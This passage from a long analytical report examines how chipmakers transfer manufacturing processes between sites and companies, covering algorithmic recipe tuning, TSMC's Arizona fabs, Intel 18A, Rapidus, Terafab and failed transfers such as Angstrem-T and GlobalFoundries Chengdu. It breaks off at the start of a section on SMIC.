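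The algorithm began with quick microscope inspections and, once it had found a promising region, moved on to tests that break the dies. This is similar to running short loops before the whole process. A technician operated the machine, but experts had already decided how much weight to give each goal.

On production wafers, the search took about three weeks and used four wafers. An engineer would normally need two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved neither time nor material. It mainly reduced the need for expertise, which could greatly help a new fab with few experienced staff.

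| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Acceptable quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starting recipe | 3.70 | No |
| Standard recipe, improved by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Best recipe tested during the algorithm's search | 2.81 | Yes |
| Recipe predicted from all the algorithm's data | 3.25 | Yes |
| Predicted recipe, improved by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

The algorithm's predicted recipe was 8% faster than the engineer's, and the gain rose to 34% after an engineer refined that recipe. This seems to be the reverse of the Lam result, since here the human did best by working last. But the algorithm could start from some of the standard recipes that people had developed for other materials, at least in the first experiment on plain silicon, and lessons from that experiment carried over to the production wafers.

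The 34% improvement also isn't a fair measure of what the algorithm added, because the final recipe came from a three-week search plus an engineer's work, and no engineer was given the same extra time to improve the earlier recipe. Each recipe ran on a single wafer for the final comparison, and some of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes the machine. Still, it is a real improvement on a real product, and the algorithm found laser settings that contradicted engineers' usual rules.

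However, dicing is much easier to study than most of chipmaking. It happens after the fab has finished the wafer, so engineers can see the result almost immediately, and they can try many recipes on different parts of one wafer. With an early etching step, they can't see the full effect until the chip is finished.

### Simulated wafers and estimated measurements

Simulation could remove some of the waiting if it were accurate enough. A digital twin is a computer model of a machine or a whole fab that engineers keep updating with real data. They can try a change on the model before testing it on wafers.

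The main difficulty is making the model match a particular machine without first running hundreds of experiments. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) calibrates an etch simulator with a few cross-sectional electron-microscope images of real wafers. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) is about generating recipes from a few trials without retraining the underlying model. A review, *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, lists several other ways to combine machine learning with physics simulators, including models that speed up simulation.

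Virtual measurement, a more modest idea, uses software to estimate properties such as film thickness from the readings of sensors inside the processing machine. This saves some of the time wafers spend queuing for measuring tools and can give engineers an estimate for every wafer instead of a small sample. It doesn't make etching or deposition faster, and the estimates can drift as the machine ages, so the fab still needs some real measurements to check them.

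A digital twin also contains only the variables that its builders thought to include. If they left out a cooling hose, engineers can't use the twin to find out that the hose is too long. A twin should therefore be most useful for finding good values for known settings, as in the Lam experiment, and least useful for finding the unknown differences that cause trouble in transfers. If its predictions don't match a real wafer, though, engineers may at least learn that something is missing.

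### Fewer experiments and faster experiments

An algorithm can reduce the number of wafers in an experiment, the number of experiments that must follow one another, or the time each one takes. Only the last two speed up a ramp by much. In this example, a fab needs six rounds of experiments to solve a problem, with 20 lots in each round and 100 days per round:

| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days | Total lots |
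|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 | 600 | 120 |
| Half as many lots per round | 6 | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| Half as many rounds | 3 | 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Each round takes half as long | 6 | 50 | 300 | 120 |
| Half as many rounds, each taking half as long | 3 | 50 | 150 | 60 |

Using fewer lots saves money but no time in this example, since all the lots in a round run together. In a crowded fab, it would save a little time by shortening the queues. Choosing better experiments can reduce the number of rounds. Priority lots and short loops, neither of which needs artificial intelligence, reduce the days per round.

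Faster analysis does little to speed up full-length experiments. If engineers take a week to analyse the results of a 100-day run, software that does it instantly shortens the cycle from 107 days to 100. In a short loop that takes 4 days, the same software would shorten the cycle from 11 days to 4, so engineers could learn almost three times as fast. Algorithms should therefore help most with problems that engineers can study in a short loop or a simulator.

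Algorithms can also reduce the number of rounds by getting more out of existing data. A fab already records which machine handled each wafer, and Bohn recommends using such records as natural experiments. Software could search them for a chamber whose wafers tend to fail, which might save engineers several rounds of guessing.

Even if an algorithm chose every setting correctly, the factory would have to run wafers through the whole process to confirm it. That takes 80 to 120 days at ordinary speed, or about two weeks if Rapidus can do what it promises for urgent lots. If the first wafers fail for a reason the model didn't include, the next attempt takes just as long.

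## Moving a process to the company's own new site

A company has the best chance of success when it moves its own process to its own new site, so if these transfers often fail, transfers to other companies should be much harder. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best-known recent test. Intel has also moved its 18A process from Oregon to Arizona, much earlier in the life of the process.

### TSMC's first Arizona fab

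On May 15, 2020, TSMC announced plans for a 5 nm fab in Arizona with a capacity of 20,000 wafers per month, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024 (TSMC, 2020). Construction began in April 2021 (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). The company celebrated the arrival of the first tools in December 2022 (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, SemiAnalysis).

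In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production would slip to 2025. The fab ran its first engineering wafers in April 2024, by then on the 4 nm process, a refinement of 5 nm. That October, chief executive C.C. Wei still expected volume production at the beginning of 2025, but in later remarks copied on SemiWiki, he said it had started in the fourth quarter of 2024.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
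|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to first tools | April 2021 to December 2022 | 20 months |
| First tools to engineering wafers | December 2022 to April 2024 | 16 months |
| Engineering wafers to volume production | April 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2024 | 6 to 8 months |

By TSMC's dates, the fab met the target set in 2020 despite the announced delay, although starting volume production does not mean reaching full capacity.

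The last row of the table is the most informative about process know-how. At 80 to 120 days per learning cycle, six to eight months leaves time for about two full cycles, or three at most. If the Arizona engineers had needed to rediscover a large part of the process, they could hardly have finished so soon. (They will have done some of the process work earlier, while they were testing each newly installed tool, and short loops would have given them extra rounds.)

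### What caused the delay

Liu blamed the delay on a lack of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip fab. These workers connect machines to gas, water, vacuum and power, and don't need to know how to tune an etch. The fab also ran no engineering wafers until nine months after Liu spoke, so bad yields can't have caused the delay.

It is less clear how much of the delay the worker shortage explains. Fortune (2023) reports that TSMC was negotiating with the US government over faster visas at the time, and a shortage of skilled Americans supported its case. *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024) also mentions safety and management problems, and an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023. Neither article gives the number of months lost to each problem, so any ranking of the causes is a guess. But all of these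 problems were with putting up and equipping the building.

TSMC also had to transfer its know-how in construction. Many chipmakers hire one contractor to deliver a complete fab. TSMC instead puts each part of the project out to tender separately and coordinates the contractors itself, which Patel and colleagues say saves time and money. This works well in Taiwan, where the contractors have built many TSMC fabs. TSMC brought some of them to Arizona, where Patel and colleagues count three Taiwanese and two American companies on the project. Permits in Arizona took about twice as long as in Taiwan, where the law limits how long officials can spend on some of them.

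### People who moved in both directions

TSMC trained new American engineers in Taiwan and sent experienced Taiwanese staff to Arizona. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that TSMC confirmed it was sending hundreds of people who knew its fabs to help with the installation. Quartz cites a Nikkei Asia report of a task force of more than 500 people.

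The trainees sent to Taiwan and the engineers who had already started up several fabs probably carried different kinds of knowledge. A trainee at a working fab learns what normal readings, wafers and shifts look like, but may not see the faults that appear in a new fab, because a mature one has few of them. An experienced engineer has seen many of these faults and can recognise them in Arizona, but has to be there when they happen.

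Tool makers' field engineers also carry know-how between sites. They install and service their company's machines for many customers, so someone who has spent years on one model of etcher in Taiwan can look after the same model in Phoenix. TSMC's public statements about Arizona concern its own staff, so the field engineers' contribution is hard to judge. It could be large, because much of the know-how for a single tool belongs to its maker.

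Some experimental evidence suggests that watching an experienced person helps. In *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups*, Letmathe and Rößler (2019) ran a laboratory experiment in which people went through consecutive production ramp-ups. What participants learned in one ramp-up helped them in the next, and they learned new tasks better when they could observe and imitate someone else. Letmathe and Rößler conclude that a manufacturer should care about more than a steep learning curve in the current ramp-up, because the experience also helps in later ones, and that it should consider workers' previous experience when assigning tasks.

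This supports sending experienced staff to a new site, but it doesn't tell a chipmaker how many to send or for how long. Any task that fits into a laboratory session is far simpler than a chip process. Imitation works best when the learner can see what the expert does and whether it succeeded. In a fab, the results of an adjustment may not appear for three months, and the expert may have left the site by then. Letmathe and Rößler leave the psychological processes behind the effect to future research, so it is hard to say which parts of a fab engineer's job the result should apply to.

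### Suppliers that stayed behind

TSMC couldn't move everything to Arizona. Cliff Hou, a senior executive at the company, attributes its success to a "one-hour semiconductor ecosystem" in Taiwan, meaning that its fabs can get anything they need within an hour. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no factory in Arizona, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data that Patel and colleagues cite.

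TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on Linde, an industrial gas company. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at Linde's plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the fab, which had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. Copy Exactly would have required engineers to justify this difference in advance. TSMC may well have done so, and it could have had the same accident with its own system. Still, the outage shows that a copied recipe depends on outside suppliers, which may differ between sites.

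### The four-point yield claim

The best-known evidence that the Arizona transfer worked is a single remark by Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's US division, on a webinar on October 23, 2024. According to one listener's account to Bloomberg, he said that the share of usable chips in Arizona was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. TSMC wouldn't comment on this directly, and referred to Wei's statement a week earlier that the fab had "a very good yield". The Potomac Institute, which hosted the webinar, later called the comparison one of the main points of the event, which makes it more likely that the listener heard correctly but adds no data.

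The claim covers only early production, and Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The 4 nm process had been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, so TSMC had already optimised it. The Arizona fab was also making mostly small dies of around 1 cm², for AMD and Apple, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of almost 8 cm².

Die size alone could account for the whole gap. At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², small dies yield about 90% and large, Nvidia-sized dies about 45%. If both sites had that density and the Taiwanese average counts every wafer equally, having the large dies on 9% of Taiwan's wafers would lower that average by 4 points.

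The Arizona fab could even have been the worse one. If its defect density was 0.15, 50% higher than Taiwan's 0.1, and it made only small dies, it would yield 86%. A Taiwanese fab with large dies on a fifth of its wafers would average 81%.

Cassidy may have allowed for this, since he said "comparable". If he did, the lead would be surprisingly large for a near-copy of the original fab, even one with newer tools and cleaner pipes. For dies of 1 cm², raising yield from 90% to 94% means having about 41% fewer defects. It seems more likely that the lead partly reflects easier products.

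TSMC doesn't seem to have released a later comparison between the sites, and the Arizona subsidiary's accounts are a poor guide to its yields. The subsidiary made a profit of NT$4.232 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million in the third, according to Commercial Times figures cited by TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. Scrapping a few million dollars' worth of wafers would explain little of that drop, so other costs must have changed as well. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was contributing to profits again by July 2026. A fab with terrible yields would struggle to do this, but one with yields a few percentage points below Taiwan's could do it easily at TSMC's prices.

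Arizona seems to have avoided anything like the Intel U, and Patel and colleagues also consider the yield a good sign, given how quickly the fab ramped up.

### The second Arizona fab

TSMC's next building in Phoenix will run the 3 nm process. On October 15, 2026, Wei said that construction was complete, tools were arriving, and volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned (UDN, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*).

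| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| Original target for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| First tools | December 2022 | Around October 2026 |
| Volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| First tools to volume production | About 2 years | 9 to 12 months (planned) |

If TSMC keeps to this plan, it will have halved the time between the first tools and volume production. However, the fab is early only compared with a revised schedule. TSMC first aimed for 2026, then moved the date to 2027 or 2028, so production in late 2027 would still be about a year later than originally planned.

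Some of the gain probably comes from learning about the site. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German article based on a Commercial Times report, says TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. It attributes this to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. If that is right, this learning saved about three to six months. The estimate is rough, because the article also says the earliest US projects took up to three years, which doesn't fit with six quarters unless the two figures cover different stages of the work.

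Several other things also differ between the two fabs:

- **Demand.** When Wei brought the date forward in January 2026, he gave his American customers' demand as the reason, according to Focus Taiwan. A company can speed up a project by paying for overtime and giving it priority, without having learned anything.
- **An emptier calendar.** TSMC had finished the building by January 2026, about nine months before the tools were due. Contractors could have used those months to install pipes and cables that would otherwise have held up the tools.
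- **An older process.** TSMC started 3 nm production in 2022, so the process will be nearly five years old when it starts in Arizona. The 4 nm process was about half that age.
- **Neighbours.** The buildings share some infrastructure, and the new one can borrow people who have already started up a fab next door. This is the sort of carry-over between ramp-ups that Letmathe and Rößler found in their experiment.

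Only the last of these is learning, and it is partly learning about the process. TSMC's third fab should help a little to separate the causes. Chen reports that its tools are due in September 2027. If that fab also takes nine months, learning about the site has probably ended. If it runs a newer process and takes much longer, the age of the 3 nm process probably mattered more than experience in Phoenix.

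### Kumamoto and older processes

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, belongs to JASM, a joint venture, and its main customer is Sony. The fab makes image sensors and car chips on 28 nm and 16 nm-class processes, which don't need EUV machines. According to TrendForce, Wei said it began volume production in late 2024 "with good yield". Patel and colleagues put the start in 2025, which may only be because they define volume production more strictly.

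Kumamoto is an easier test than Arizona because its processes have fewer steps than 4 nm and TSMC had run them for many years. Any theory of tacit knowledge would predict good yields when a company moves its own old process to a new site.

TSMC may also have moved some of the machines. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports, partly as speculation, that the company has been shipping older equipment from Taiwan to Kumamoto. The motive it gives is financial, since the tools are already depreciated and would help the fab become profitable sooner. If the report is true, shipping the tools would be an unusually direct way to move embodied process knowledge. An etcher whose valve someone adjusted years ago would arrive with the valve still adjusted, even if nobody knew about the adjustment. But the machine would be connected to different pipes and exposed to different air, so some of the old adjustments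 could be wrong.

A second Kumamoto fab will be a harder test. Patel and colleagues expected it to introduce a 7 nm-class process, but Wei now says it will make 3 nm chips from 2028. That will take Japan from 16 nm to 3 nm in one step. Experience with an old process next door will help much more with suppliers and permits than with EUV.

### Intel's 18A in Arizona

TSMC waits until a process is mature before sending it abroad. Intel moved its 18A process to Arizona while its engineers were still struggling to raise yield in Oregon. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Intel announced that Fab 52 in Arizona had become fully operational, although Tom's Hardware reported that November that mass production was still in Oregon.

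Intel has never given an exact yield for 18A in its public statements on the ramp, but it has described the trend:

| Date | What Intel said |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Progress had been "sort of erratic" in March, but yield was now improving by the industry's usual 7% or so per month |
| January 2026 | Yields were making "steady progress", with work still to do |
| July 2026 | Output had risen a lot during the quarter, and yields were ahead of expectations |
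| October 2026 | Higher yields and shorter cycle times had helped to reduce the foundry division's loss |

The statement for November comes from John Pitzer, who handles Intel's investor relations, in HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*. The next two come from Intel and Intel (2026) in comments on quarterly results. The last, from Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter*, covers all of Intel's fabs, not just those making 18A.

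Pitzer's 7% is ambiguous. If yield starts at 30% and each month's yield is 7% higher than the last, it takes about ten months to reach 60%. If yield gains 7 percentage points a month, it takes just over four. Neither rate can continue for long, because yield can't go above 100%.

TechSpot reports a more specific outside estimate from BlueFin Research Partners, an analyst firm, which suggested in a July 2026 note that 18A's defect density has probably fallen to around 0.1 per cm². According to the same article, Fab 52 and a fab in Oregon together make about 30,000 wafers per month. Intel has not confirmed these analyst figures.

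All of this evidence describes 18A as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the low yields in 2025 came from the process, the transfer or both. Since Oregon was making most of the chips when progress was erratic, the process was probably the main problem. But Intel's statements are also consistent with Fab 52's yield being 10 percentage points below Oregon's for months.

Intel's plans are weak evidence that it trusts its Arizona fab. In October 2026 it was still ramping up 18A at Fab 52 in Arizona and was installing tools early in Fab 62 next door, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*. It also planned to convert some of its 18A capacity in Oregon to an older process, Intel 3. Intel would be reluctant to do that if 18A worked properly only in Oregon. However, its stated reason is to make more server chips while demand for PCs is weak,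 and it might accept somewhat worse yields in Arizona to do so.

The conversion in Oregon also shows that adding capacity would take time even for a company that knew everything about the process. Intel already has the building, the staff and a process that it runs in volume, yet it doesn't expect the extra Intel 3 wafers to enter production until the second half of 2027. Much of that time goes on obtaining and installing tools, checking that they work, and running wafers through the whole process.

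### How hard the transfers were

These cases suggest that an experienced chipmaker can move even a leading-edge process to a new site with decent yields if people, tools and suppliers move with it. The evidence on yields is stronger for TSMC than for Intel, because Intel's figures combine the two sites. The transfers were slow and expensive, mostly because of the building, the equipment and the location.

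TSMC hasn't always found such transfers easy. In 1996 it founded WaferTech, a joint venture with three of its customers, to build a fab in Camas, Washington. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had expected costs close to Taiwan's and later called this "extremely naive". Patel and colleagues say that nearly every cost exceeded its estimate and that relations between the local managers and headquarters became strained. It took four years and a senior executive from Taiwan to get the fab running normally, and even then its profit margins on identical products were 20–25% lower. TSMC was copying its own process here too, but Chang recalls difficulties with costs, people and culture and doesn't mention yield.

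Costs are still higher abroad. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce the whole company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. Less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity is outside Taiwan. If those fabs bring in a tenth of its revenue and lower the overall margin by 2.5 points, their own margin must be about 25 points below that of the Taiwanese fabs. Low yields could account for some of this gap, but so could wages, imported materials and the cost of new buildings. TSMC evidently thinks it can live with the difference, since it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona on the same call. (Political pressure from Washington may have made the decision easier.)

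Both companies had also been opening fabs for decades, and they prefer to talk about transfers that go well. A less experienced company could do much worse with the same documents.

Even TSMC can do this at only a few sites at once. About 87% of its 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, and 500 is a tiny share of that workforce, but only a small part of it will have started up a leading-edge fab before. When rumours spread in 2025 of a TSMC fab in the United Arab Emirates, Patel and colleagues thought the project might have interfered with the plans for Arizona because there are "only so many Taiwanese engineers available". TSMC can order more tools, but new engineers need years of experience before they can lead a fab's start-up.

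## Moving a process to another company

When a process moves to another company, the receiving company's engineers depend on the owner to answer their questions, and the owner decides how many to answer. Samsung and IBM shared their work with the receiving company. AMD sold a used production line to a Russian company. In China, SMIC hired people from TSMC, and the memory maker CXMT hired people from Samsung. Courts later had to decide what those people had brought with them.

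### Samsung's 14 nm process at GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries was developing its own 14 nm process until April 2014, when it dropped it and licensed Samsung's. It installed Samsung's process at Fab 8 in Malta, New York, which was already making 28 nm chips. The two companies used their copy-smart method to match their fabs.

Samsung announced volume production of the first version of its 14 nm process in February 2015 and of an improved version in January 2016. AMD, the main early customer at Malta, used the improved version, and its first graphics card with a 14 nm chip from GlobalFoundries went on sale at the end of June 2016. That was 26 months after the licence and five months after Samsung announced the improved version. Since wafers take about three months to process, GlobalFoundries was probably making the chip in quantity by March. It therefore spent much of the 26 months waiting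 for Samsung to finish its own process.

This is the best result of any transfer between companies discussed here, although it gives little information about yield. AMD's chip measured about 2.3 cm². At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², 79% of the dies would work, and at 0.3 about half would. AMD could have launched its card in either case, and GlobalFoundries would have absorbed some of the difference as lower profit.

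GlobalFoundries had advantages that most licensees lack. It had a finished building, engineers who had already started up a fab, and many of the right tools. It had also worked with Samsung for years in the Common Platform alliance, so engineers at the two companies had some practice at comparing fabs. Samsung had a commercial reason to help, because large customers are more willing to commit to a process if a second supplier can make the same chip.

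The licence seems to have taught GlobalFoundries enough about the process to improve it. In 2017 it announced an improved 12 nm version, and AMD was selling processors made on it by the following spring. But in August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped work on its own 7 nm process, citing the cost and the small number of customers who would need it.

### IBM's 2 nm process at Rapidus

Rapidus, the Japanese foundry that wants to process wafers one at a time, had no fab when it agreed in December 2022 to develop IBM's 2 nm technology for production. A group of large Japanese companies had set it up that August with government support.

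IBM showed a 2 nm test chip in May 2021, made at a research centre in Albany, New York. But IBM had handed its chip factories over to GlobalFoundries in 2015, so it had no volume fab to run the process in. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to Albany to work on the process with IBM's staff. Many were veterans of Japan's older chip companies who knew how a fab works but had never made anything close to 2 nm.

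| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Agreement with IBM |
| September 2023 | Construction starts in Chitose, Hokkaido |
| December 2024 | First EUV machine arrives |
| April 2025 | Pilot line starts |
| July 2025 | First working 2 nm transistors |
| 2027 | Planned volume production |

Rapidus went from its first EUV machine to a working transistor in seven months, which is quick. TSMC needed 16 months in Arizona to get from its first tools to engineering wafers, although it was filling a large fab and Rapidus only a pilot line. The transistors show that the Albany engineers brought home enough know-how to build the hardest part of the chip, but Rapidus still has to reach a good yield.

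IBM can't help Rapidus much with volume production of 2 nm chips, because it has never done it either. When GlobalFoundries had a problem, Samsung might already have seen it on one of its own lines, but a problem at Rapidus may be new to everyone. Rapidus's engineers are also changing the equipment during the transfer, so some steps that used batch tools in Albany will need new recipes for single-wafer tools. If Rapidus has poor yields in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the transfer failed or the process was never ready.

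The agreement also led GlobalFoundries to sue IBM in April 2023, alleging that IBM had given Rapidus and Intel trade secrets that GlobalFoundries had acquired along with IBM's factories. The companies settled in January 2025 without publishing the terms, so no court decided whether IBM had shared trade secrets. But the dispute shows how hard it is for a company to stop using know-how it has sold, because IBM's researchers still had their knowledge after the sale.

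### Terafab and Intel's 14A

Terafab, a chip complex that Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, plan to build in Texas, is an unfinished test of moving a process to another company. It is harder than Rapidus in some ways because neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run a leading-edge fab.

Musk may have wanted to avoid the test. *Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian article based on a report in the Korean trade paper The Elec, says he first tried to buy manufacturing capacity from Intel, TSMC and Micron, but they turned him down. A working fab would normally have come with its tuned tools and most of its staff, while a licence includes neither unless the contract provides for them.

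Intel joined the project in April 2026. Later that month, Musk said Terafab would use 14A, the process Intel is developing to follow 18A, and that 14A would probably be "fairly mature" by the time Terafab grew large. The Indian Express's *Intel lands Tesla as first major customer for 14A chip technology* pointed out that nobody yet knew who would pay for the tools or operate the factory.

Some of the terms have since leaked. Boursorama's *TSMC n'a pas très envie de céder sa technologie à la Terafab* relays a report by The Information that Intel has agreed to license 14A and provide technical support while Terafab builds up its own production. 聯合新聞網's *The Information：特斯拉與英特爾洽談生產AI晶片*, also citing The Information, adds that the Terafab team has begun receiving information about 14A and that Intel employees are helping it assess equipment.

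The companies have said much less. A Reuters report from October, published in The Standard as *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, notes that they haven't revealed how the collaboration would work in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* says it is unclear whether Intel will help to ramp up production. Any licence would include the documents, but Terafab would resemble GlobalFoundries in 2014 only if Intel also helped during the ramp.

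Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, reports that Terafab has also hired Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel and ran fabs in Arizona, and that he has moved to Austin to lead the work. He will know a lot about starting up an Intel fab, but TSMC reportedly used a task force of more than 500 people for its first Arizona fab, even though it was moving a process it had already run for years.

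### Who would run the fab

Terafab has also talked to TSMC, but the talks stalled over who would run the fab. On October 7, 2026, Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it. Eight days later, C.C. Wei confirmed the discussions on TSMC's earnings call but said "the fab has to be run by TSMC", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives control over production as his reason.

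Wei said the ownership could take either form, so TSMC seems willing to use someone else's building and money as long as its own people operate the tools. 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*, reports a view in the chip industry that manufacturers worry about their know-how passing to Musk's companies, which could then become competitors. Wei didn't mention this worry, but it would be sensible, because a customer's engineers who spent two years beside TSMC's could learn a lot that isn't listed in any licence.

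In early November, Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps Overnight* relayed a DIGITIMES report of new talks about operational control, joint investment and technology. The companies had not confirmed it. If TSMC did end up running the fab, Terafab would no longer be a transfer to another company, but another TSMC site on someone else's property.

The two plans would also be hard to combine. Tom's Hardware points out that a fab equipped for 14A would need different tools, materials and contamination controls to run a TSMC process, and that Intel's licence would almost certainly restrict who could see its information. TSMC would in effect have to build a separate fab inside the same complex.

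### Terafab's schedule

On the call Reuters reported, Musk said Terafab was aiming for a working test chip at its Austin research facility in about May or June 2027. He said volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 was "at least in the set of possible outcomes", and called these time frames "insanely fast". The test chip would consist of SRAM, a simple memory circuit that chipmakers often use to develop a process because its regular pattern makes faults easy to locate.

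The reported equipment delivery dates make the test chip look doubtful. 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元* says at least one EUV machine has slipped from late 2026 to early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* gives a later date and adds that the machine could sit idle while workers finish the building. The accounts also disagree about the cause of the delay, which one attributes to ASML's deliveries and another to the unfinished Terafab building.

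Rapidus needed about three months from the delivery of its EUV machine to its first exposure. If Terafab's machine arrives in February and setup goes as quickly, it could expose its first wafers in May, but they would still have to go through the rest of the process. If the machine arrives in June, Terafab can't make a 14A test chip that month on its own tools. It could ask Intel to expose the EUV layers, or make the first test chip on a simpler process without EUV, but neither chip would show that Terafab can make 14A chips on its own.

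The volume target is harder to judge. It leaves 12 to 15 months between a mid-2027 delivery and the third quarter of 2028. TSMC took about two years for the same stage at its first Arizona fab. It plans to take 9 to 12 months at its second, which will use an old process and have an experienced fab next door. Terafab will have neither advantage, and its volume fab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, is on a separate site from the Austin laboratory. Its engineers would have to learn 14A in Austin while the volume fab is under construction.

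Musk also wants to change the tools. According to 박, he plans to start with standard equipment, modify it for higher throughput, and build custom machines wherever there is a bottleneck. He said the TSMC and Samsung fabs he had visited didn't use custom equipment. Changing the tools is the opposite of Copy Exactly, though Tesla may well be good at building machinery. Terwiesch and Xu's model favours freezing the process when starting knowledge is low and learning is difficult, which describes Terafab fairly well. Each modified tool would also make Intel's data a poorer guide to what Terafab's wafers should look like.

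Infobae's *TSMC confirma conversaciones para colaborar con el proyecto de chips* (2026) puts first-phase investment at more than $16.8 billion, with about 3,000 jobs. Terafab has told suppliers that it wants a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 of them for memory, according to a Nikkei report relayed by 聯合新聞網. By comparison, TSMC expects to make about 120,000 wafers a month on its 2 nm process by the end of 2026. Intel's 14A process is for processors, so the memory wafers, which are most of Terafab's planned output, would need a second process that Terafab either gets from another owner or develops itself.

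If Terafab is late, Tesla's fallback is to have Intel make its chips in Intel's own fabs. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk’s Plan B?* reports that no manufacturing agreement has been announced and that the volumes, prices and dates have not been disclosed. If Tesla starts selling products with 14A chips in 2028, those chips will be evidence of a process transfer only if they were made at Terafab.

### AMD's Dresden line at Angstrem-T

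In about 2008 Angstrem-T, a company in Zelenograd, near Moscow, bought a complete set of working machines from Fab 30, AMD's processor plant in Dresden, along with a licence for AMD's 130 nm process. AMD was refitting the building for larger wafers and no longer needed the old tools. The Russian state development bank, VEB, provided a credit line of €815 million.

The tools had already made good chips on that process, and they would arrive with AMD's adjustments in place. But the clean room in Zelenograd wasn't ready, and the equipment sat in storage in the Netherlands for years. Angstrem-T didn't report trial production until around 2016. The plant never came close to full output, and in 2019 a Moscow court declared the company bankrupt. VEB moved the plant to a new company, NM-Tech.

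Storage must have done some harm. Seals dry out, pumps seize, and toolmakers stop supplying parts and software for old models. Technicians who reconnect an etcher after six years will replace some of its parts and recalibrate the rest, which erases many of the adjustments that made a used tool valuable. The people who remembered why they had made those adjustments had since taken other jobs in Dresden. Still, used chip equipment is widely traded, and buyers routinely get stored tools working.

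Sanctions probably contributed to the plant's failure, because they made parts, service and foreign customers harder to get just as it was starting up. They can't account for the years in storage, since Western restrictions on Russia began only in 2014 and the United States didn't add Angstrem-T to its sanctions until 2016, about eight years after the purchase.

Debt seems the best explanation for the final collapse. At an assumed 6%, interest on the full €815 million would be €49 million a year. If the fab sold 15,000 wafers a month for €500 each, roughly what a mature process might earn, its revenue would be €90 million a year. Interest would take more than half of that before the company paid for staff, power or silicon. At a tenth of that output, revenue would cover less than a fifth of the interest. Each year of delay also made the process older, and by 2016 the leading foundries had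 been making 130 nm chips for about 15 years.

So Angstrem-T is weaker evidence about know-how than it first appears. AMD doesn't seem to have sent a large team to Zelenograd, and engineers with no 130 nm experience may well have struggled. But a company with a skilled team and the same loan, building delays and small home market would probably have gone bankrupt too.

### GlobalFoundries' empty fab in Chengdu

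GlobalFoundries' plant in Chengdu failed without any technical trouble. In February 2017 the company and the city government announced a joint venture. Press reports put the total investment at about $10 billion. The plant was to start in 2018 with older processes from GlobalFoundries' Singapore fabs and add 22FDX, a newer low-power process developed in Dresden, in 2019.

The partners put up the fab building. In October 2018, two months after giving up on 7 nm, GlobalFoundries dropped the first phase of the project and began to renegotiate the rest. The fab had made no chips by May 2020, when GlobalFoundries told the remaining staff that the venture was closing.

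The owner was willing to help, at least at first, and it knew both processes thoroughly. But it lacked enough customers to fill another fab, and it was cutting its spending while trade relations between the United States and China were getting worse. If Chengdu had installed its tools and then closed for the same reasons, observers might easily have blamed the difficulty of transferring a process. It is similarly unclear whether that difficulty explains what happened at Angstrem-T.

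### TSMC's suits against SMIC

SMIC, now China's largest foundry, is the best-documented example of a company that got a process without the owner's consent. Richard Chang founded it in Shanghai in 2000. He had spent about 20 years at Texas Instruments, where he helped start up fabs in several countries, and had then run a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought.

SMIC broke ground in August 2000 and began pilot production 13 months later. It was making 0.18-micron chips for customers in 2002, about three years after TSMC.

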